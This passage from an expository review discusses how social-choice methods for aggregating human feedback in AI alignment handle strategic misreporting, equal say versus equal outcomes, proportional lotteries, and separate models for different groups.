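Drawing labellers at random can still serve people badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that total welfare can fall to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. They didn't find this pattern in four datasets of real choices, including one with 2,387 annotators of chatbot responses. Of the methods they compared, random drawing produced the smallest differences in welfare between people when they modelled choices as nearly deterministic. But it still left some of the chatbot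 annotators worse off than choosing responses at random would have.

### Splitting a group to gain votes

A group can also gain influence by registering as several groups. Suppose the third group in the example splits into three groups that all honestly report 0.6.

| Rule | Setting before the split | Setting after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the groups | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Midpoint | 0.40 | 0.40 |
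| Median of the groups | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The median, which exaggeration couldn't move, now gives the third group everything it wants. The midpoint doesn't change, because it depends only on the extremes. But if half of the third group wants 0.4 and half wants 0.8, splitting the group raises the highest report to 0.8 and the midpoint to 0.5. That helps the half that wants 0.8 and hurts the other half.

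If people are counted instead of groups, a group gains nothing by splitting, but people have a reason to open fake accounts. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses *false-name-proofness*, the requirement that nobody benefits from taking part several times under different names. A developer can meet this requirement by verifying identities, though participants lose some privacy.

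Copying responses can also shift a model, even if nobody votes twice. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, under a standard way of learning rewards, adding near-duplicate responses can change the scores of other responses. A group that supplies many of the responses could therefore gain influence without adding any labellers.

### Who is likely to misreport?

Feffer et al. and Kleine Buening et al. analyse what strategic people would do, but neither paper documents a real group that misreported its preferences to steer a model. The risk of misreporting depends on what participants want and how much they know about the rule.

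Paid annotators usually have little reason to misreport their preferences strategically, because each is one of many, may never use the model, and gets paid whatever they answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, but few are likely to know how that works.

Careless answers are a more likely problem, and they can distort results in a consistent direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports experiments in which removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A strategyproof rule doesn't help, because it gives people a reason to be honest but not to make an effort. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan therefore model effort and truthfulness together in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*.

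Organised users are a more serious concern because they care about the model's behaviour, can agree on what to report, and may be able to open extra accounts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This could filter out random or hostile feedback, but it might also reduce the influence of people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

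Client firms have the strongest incentives and the most opportunity to misstate their preferences. There are few of them, each has a lot at stake, and they often know the rule being used. In federated learning, the server may also have to rely on the losses they report. Under q-fair learning with q = 1, for instance, a client that doubles its reported loss doubles the weight on its gradient.

A firm also reports for many people, which can let it manipulate even the median. Suppose one firm's three users want 0, 0.6 and 0.6, another firm's two users both want 0.3, and each firm wants the lowest total error for its own users. The median of the five honest reports is 0.3, which gives the first firm's users a total error of 0.9. If that firm claims that all three want 0.6, the median rises to 0.6 and their total error falls to 0.6. The firm gains by misreporting the preference of the user who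 wants 0, whose error doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

Developers can also charge firms, which would be hard to do with the public. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that the midpoint becomes strategyproof if each participant pays the distance between the setting with its report and the setting without it. In the example with wishes of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the third group would pay 0.2 if it were honest and 0.4 if it reported 1. The extra payment cancels its gain from exaggerating, provided it cares equally about money and error. Developers could therefore keep the worst-case error as low as possible, but they would have to charge a group more for wanting something unusual.

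## Can a system be built that meets both standards?

A shared model can meet both standards when the groups' preferences happen to balance, or when everyone likes some compromise about equally. Otherwise developers have to choose between the standards or give different groups different answers. Separate answers can remove the conflict, but small groups may have too little data for a good model of their own, and some decisions allow only one answer.

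### An equal share of one lottery

In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, the agents share a policy that assigns a probability to each option, and the chosen option affects every agent. Under an equal-say policy with N agents, each agent controls 1/N of the total probability and must put all of it on its favourite option. An agent with several equally good favourites can divide its share among them.

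Suppose two agents want option 1, a third wants option 2, and each gets a benefit of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other option. The paper works out three policies for this case:

| Aim | Probabilities of options 1 and 2 | Expected benefits | Equal-say score | Equality score | Total-benefit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Equal outcomes | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.75 |
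| Greatest total benefit | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

The equal-say score is the largest part of the probability that one can trace to the agents' equal shares. Under the second policy, the first agent can place its full 1/3 on option 1, which leaves 1/6 for the second agent. The third places its full 1/3 on option 2, so the score is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/6. The equality score is 1 minus the amount by which the average squared gap between two agents' benefits exceeds the smallest average any policy could reach. The total-benefit score is the total benefit divided by the highest possible total.

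The first two policies choose option 2 with probabilities 1/3 and 1/2, which match the equal-influence and equal-error settings in the earlier example with one setting. But the system now chooses randomly between two answers instead of giving one answer in between.

The paper defines an agent's *decision share* as the probability that the policy picks that agent's favourite. Under the equal-say policy, the decision shares are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, even though each agent directs a third of the probability. Despite its name, the decision share is closer to what voting theory calls success than to influence.

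The equal-say score also depends only on the final probabilities. A developer who chose 2/3 and 1/3 without asking anyone would get a perfect score, although by Estlund's reasoning a vote that never took place can't justify the result.

The paper also applies core stability, discussed earlier for federated clients, to decision shares instead of utility. A coalition can object if its proportional share of the probability is enough to raise one member's decision share without lowering any other member's. The two agents who want option 1 could object to the equal-outcomes policy, because their proportional share is 2/3 of the probability but option 1 gets only 1/2. The third agent could object to the policy with the greatest total benefit, but no coalition could object to the equal-say policy.

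When agents have several favourites, many policies give them an equal say, and some are wasteful. If one agent likes A and B equally and another likes only B, the first agent's half could go to A, though B would satisfy both agents. The paper therefore uses the policy with the highest product of decision shares, which here always chooses B, and proves that such a policy is always stable.

### Why equal say and equal outcomes can conflict

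The paper's proof uses one agent who disagrees with all the others. This agent gets a benefit of M, between 0 and 1, from option 1 and nothing from any other option. The other N − 1 agents get a benefit of 1 from option 2 and nothing from any other option.

An equal say requires probabilities of 1/N for option 1 and (N − 1)/N for option 2. The expected benefits are then

M/N for the first agent and (N − 1)/N for each of the others.

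Since M is less than 1 and N − 1 is at least 1, the first agent always gets less. But if the system picks option 1 with probability 1/(1 + M) and option 2 otherwise, every agent gets the same benefit, M/(1 + M). So no equal-say policy can make outcomes as equal as possible. With three agents and M = 0.8, the equal-say policy gives the first agent 0.27 and the others 0.67, while the equal-outcomes policy gives everyone 0.44.

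The proof shows that the standards can conflict, but they don't always. With two agents who want different options and value them equally, both standards give each option a probability of 1/2. The standards also agree for larger groups of agents if every option that anyone wants has the same number of supporters and all supporters value their option equally.

### Simulated agents and real voters

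The paper compared policies in 7,776 simulated cases with two to ten agents and two to ten options. These are the average scores:

| Aim of the policy | Equal say | Equality | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equal outcomes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Greatest total benefit | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Best result for the worst-off agent | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The paper concludes that an equal say costs little in outcomes, whereas pursuing good outcomes sacrifices an equal say.

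The size of that sacrifice depends on how much the agents disagree. When they have nearly the same ranking, the equal-say policy is almost identical to the one with the greatest total benefit. As they disagree more, the outcome-based policies score lower on equal say, except for the equal-outcomes policy, which scores higher. That policy does badly when agents agree because it may have to reject the option everyone prefers. For example, if option A gives two agents benefits of 1 and 0.6, and option B gives them 0.5 each, both agents prefer A, but the policy chooses B because it gives them equal benefits.

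The scores near 1 are less impressive than they look. The equality score squares the gaps, so a difference of 0.14 between two agents' benefits lowers it by only 0.02 if a different policy could have made them equal. Even the policy that maximizes total benefit and ignores equality scores 0.97.

Many of the simulated cases were also easy. Only a sixth gave every agent a single favourite, and ties make it easier to combine an equal say with other aims. In a twelfth of the cases, every agent liked all the options equally, so any policy would have had three perfect scores.

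A more informative test used real rankings of four options from a sample of 50 people. It assigned benefits of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1 to their first to fourth choices. The equal-say policy scored 0.99 on equal say and 0.90 on total benefit. The policy with the greatest total benefit scored only 0.38 on equal say, which suggests that it always picked an option that 19 of the 50 people ranked first.

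Picking one of the four options at random would give each of these people an average benefit of 0.5, because everyone has the same four benefits in some order. Average outcomes would be equal even though nobody's ranking had any effect. The equal-outcomes policy had a total-benefit score of 0.80. If that policy was this lottery, the equal-say policy achieved only half of the possible improvement over ignoring everyone.

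### Compromises that first choices miss

An equal-say policy counts only first choices. The paper defends this as deliberate, arguing that a good second choice can make up for lost benefit but not for lost representation. In its example, two children rank the seats in a car. If one always sits in the second-best seat while the other alternates between the best and the worst, they may be equally well off, but only the child who alternates ever gets the best seat.

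Giving agents an equal say can make one much worse off while barely helping the other. In another of the paper's examples, option 1 gives two agents benefits of 1 and 0, and option 2 gives them 0.99 and 1. Always picking option 2 would leave both almost perfectly satisfied. An equal say requires picking each option half the time, which raises the first agent's benefit from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts the second agent's from 1 to 0.5.

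Voting theorists have designed lotteries that give people equal power and can still choose such compromises. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) describes one called MaxParC, which lets voters transfer their share of the probability to a compromise on the condition that enough others do the same. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means that the voter approves of the option if fewer than 30% of voters don't. After working out who approves of what, the method draws one ballot at random and, from the options approved on that ballot, picks the one with the most approval overall.

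Suppose three factions make up 40%, 35% and 25% of voters, and each has a favourite that the others dislike. Option A is worth 0.9 to the first two factions and nothing to the third, and option B is worth 0.8 to everyone. If voters rate the compromises highly enough, the results are:

| Options available | Result | Expected benefit for each faction |
|---|---|---|
| The three favourites | Each wins in proportion to its faction's size | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 |
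| The favourites and A | A wins 75% of the time, the third faction's favourite 25% | 0.675, 0.675, 0.25 |
| The favourites, A and B | B always wins | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

If ballots recorded only first choices, the result would stay as in the first row even when A and B were available. In the last row, voters have equal power and equal outcomes, and everyone is better off. The two standards are compatible here only because a broadly acceptable option exists and the voting rule can select it.

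The conditions protect voters willing to compromise. If the first faction rates A at 30 and the second rates it at 0, then 60% of voters don't approve of A, so the first faction's ballots still count for its own favourite.

Heitzig and Simmons tested ten voting methods on more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0% (a voter's least preferred option) to 100% (their favourite), average satisfaction was about 57% under a random ballot, 61% under MaxParC and 67% under most of the majority methods. MaxParC thus closed less than half of the gap between the random ballot and those majority methods. But in over three quarters of cases, the difference in satisfaction between the average voter and the worst-off voter under one majority method was at least seven times the average loss from switching to MaxParC.

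A simpler rule works when voters only like or dislike each option. It draws a voter at random and, from the options that voter likes, picks the one most widely liked. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) shows that this rule is strategyproof and gives every like-minded group influence in proportion to its size, though it can miss options that would be better for everyone. Another rule in the paper avoids this problem and gives coalitions stronger guarantees, but voters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

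### Proportional shares from pairwise comparisons

To give each person's favourite response an equal share of the probability, a developer has to know which response is each person's favourite. Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal this, because different sets of favourites can produce the same comparisons. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, illustrate this with two populations:

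- In the first, a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, A, C, and the rest C, A, B.
- In the second, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third C, B, A.

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. But a third of people in the first population like B best, while nobody in the second does.

Kim and colleagues' method uses the comparisons to calculate an upper limit on the share of people who could have each response as their favourite. For each response, let u be the smallest share of people who prefer it to any one rival. People whose favourite is that response prefer it to every rival, so their share can't exceed u. The method gives each response a probability proportional to its u. In the example, u is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B and C, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Whichever population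 is the real one, each group's favourite gets a probability of at least three quarters of the group's share of the population.

They prove that the method satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity.* If a response moves up in someone's ranking, its probability can't fall.
- *Pareto efficiency.* If everyone prefers one response to another, its probability is at least as high.
- *Population-proportional alignment.* Each group's favourite gets at least a fraction α of the group's share of the population, where α can depend on the population but is always above zero.
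- *Population-bounded manipulability.* There is a limit, which depends on a group's size, on how much probability the group can win for its favourite by misreporting.

Standard RLHF without a drift penalty fails the last two, because it picks a single response even when two are almost tied.

The guarantees can be weak. With M responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every population an α above 2/M. If people split evenly on every pair of ten responses, the data doesn't favour any of them, so the safest choice is to give each a 10% probability. But one response could still be the favourite of half the population and the last choice of the other half. The general limit on manipulation is also loose. It allows a group with 20% of people to win up to 60% of the probability, although the comparisons often imply a much lower limit.

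Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule. If 60% of people prefer A to B, majority rule always picks A, while proportionality gives B some chance. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a point between the two by making each option's probability proportional to u·e^(βu). (This β is unrelated to the drift penalty.) With a 60 to 40 split, A's probability is 60% when β is 0 and 92% when β is 10.

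A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With β at 0, people preferred the recommended film to a random one 59.9% of the time, and the worst-represented group got 49% of its proportional share. With RLHF, people preferred the recommended film 77.8% of the time, but some groups got none of their share.

The results with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, are less convincing. On questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers, α was 0.088, whereas naming a colour at random would have scored at least 0.1. In theory, results should be exactly proportional when there are only two groups, but on two tests with groups of 80% and 20%, α was 0.14 and 0.50. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to noise from the AI model that sorted the responses into groups.

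Even if this method worked perfectly, it would give people an equal say but not equal outcomes. The group with 20% of the people would get its favourite 20% of the time.

Proportional shares also depend on who labels the data, and labellers may not resemble the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes either drawing a representative panel from the pool of labellers or using everyone's labels and weighting each person by their chance of selection. Suppose a pool has 800 younger and 200 older people, and a panel needs 50 of each. Each younger person has a 6.25% chance of selection and each older person a 25% chance, so an older person's labels get four times the weight. Both methods correct for the pool's makeup but still produce one model for people who disagree.

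### A separate model for each group

If each group had its own model, the settings in the earlier example would be 0, 0 and 1, and every group's error would be zero. Each group would also have full control over its own model and none over the others, so the system would meet both standards. Real groups would still differ in noise floor and amount of data, so their errors could differ too. Gopinadh and colleagues' separate models, for instance, left a gap of 9.6 points.

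While developing PAFO, which combines specialised models into one, Zhao and colleagues tested what a model gains and loses by specialising. They took a personalised reward model trained on everyone's data and trained it further on minority data alone. The figures are accuracies for the minority and the majority.

| Model | Personal-LLM | DSP |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 70.33%, 89.29% | 69.67%, 78.40% |
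| Trained further on the minority | 86.67%, 74.47% | 82.73%, 49.41% |
| PAFO | 75.00%, 91.06% | 74.47%, 78.72% |

If the developer could always send minority users to the second model and everyone else to the first, the gap on Personal-LLM would shrink from 19 points to less than 3. On DSP, the minority would be ahead by 4 points. PAFO's single model gives the minority only about 30% of the second model's gain on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP.

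Zhao and colleagues still prefer a single model, because separate models take more storage and computation and developers often don't know a user's group. On DSP, a majority user given the minority's model by mistake would get predictions no better than a coin flip.

#### What small groups lose

A group with its own reward model can't benefit from other people's data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examines this drawback in MaxMin-RLHF, which uses separate reward models. The upper limit on a reward model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's number of comparisons, so if a minority supplies 10% of the data and the majority 90%, the minority's limit is about three times as high. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the earlier film-review experiment, the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to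 the majority's.

Their remedy assumes that groups care about the same few traits but weight them differently. The model learns the traits from everyone's data and the weights from each group's own. If each response has 1,000 features and there are five traits, a group's comparisons have to determine only five weights instead of 1,000 numbers. In their experiments, this raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

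Sharing traits also makes the groups less independent than they would be with separate models. If the majority supplies 90% of the comparisons, it largely determines which traits the model learns, and a trait that matters only to the minority may be hard to detect.

### One vote for each group's model

Group models can also vote on a single shared answer. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tried this with BERT classifiers for content moderation. Annotators saw two similar comments about different groups, such as one about Catholics and one about women, and said whether it would be unfair to delete only one of them. The researchers trained nine classifiers on labels from different categories of gender, race, age and politics, and let them decide by majority vote. The alternative was one classifier trained on all the labels with equal weight.

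The vote was significantly more accurate than the single classifier for eight of the nine broad groups and for nine of 24 combinations, such as older white women who are Democrats. The single classifier wasn't significantly better for any combination. But the gaps between groups mostly remained. The figures below are balanced accuracies, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Groups | One classifier | Vote of nine | Largest gap, before and after |
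|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 62.2%, 60.2% | 66.1%, 64.3% | 2.0, 1.8 |
| Non-white, white | 56.5%, 63.0% | 60.5%, 68.4% | 6.5, 7.9 |
| Under 38, 38 and over | 55.8%, 61.3% | 55.6%, 66.0% | 5.5, 10.4 |
| Democrats, independents, Republicans | 57.7%, 66.0%, 61.7% | 61.4%, 70.6%, 63.1% | 8.3, 9.2 |

The gap between age groups nearly doubled, and the other changes are small enough to be due to chance. So giving each group's model one vote helped most people but didn't bring the groups' errors closer together.

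It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from equal weighting. Combining the votes of several models often works better than using one, so a fairer comparison would have used nine classifiers trained on everyone's labels. Because of gaps in the data, the labels were annotators' guesses about what the average American would think, not their own views.

The classifier trained on a group's own labels didn't always predict that group's labels best. On labels from non-white annotators, the classifier trained on their labels scored 55.6%, while the one trained on white annotators' labels scored 58.4%. Lerner and colleagues suggest this may be because the groups differ in how much data they have or how much their members agree.

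### Decisions with only one answer

Content moderation also shows where separate models stop being useful. A site could give each reader a personal filter that hides comments the reader finds offensive. But the site has to make a single decision about whether to delete a comment for everyone, even if the group models disagree. If it settles disagreements by a vote between the models, the same group can lose every time, as can happen when people vote.

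A lottery can share such decisions fairly evenly if there are many of them. Under the equal-say policy of 2/3 and 1/3, the third agent would get its way in about ten of 30 decisions, but in a single decision it would either win or lose completely. Heitzig and Simmons make a similar point about newlyweds. Few people would flip a coin to decide which spouse should run the household, but flipping one for each everyday decision would be better, because the stakes are lower and the wins even out.

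Lotteries also treat people in the same position differently. That may be harmless if a chatbot is sometimes blunt and sometimes gentle. It is much harder to defend if two applicants with identical circumstances ask a welfare office's system whether they qualify for a benefit, and it tells only one of them yes.
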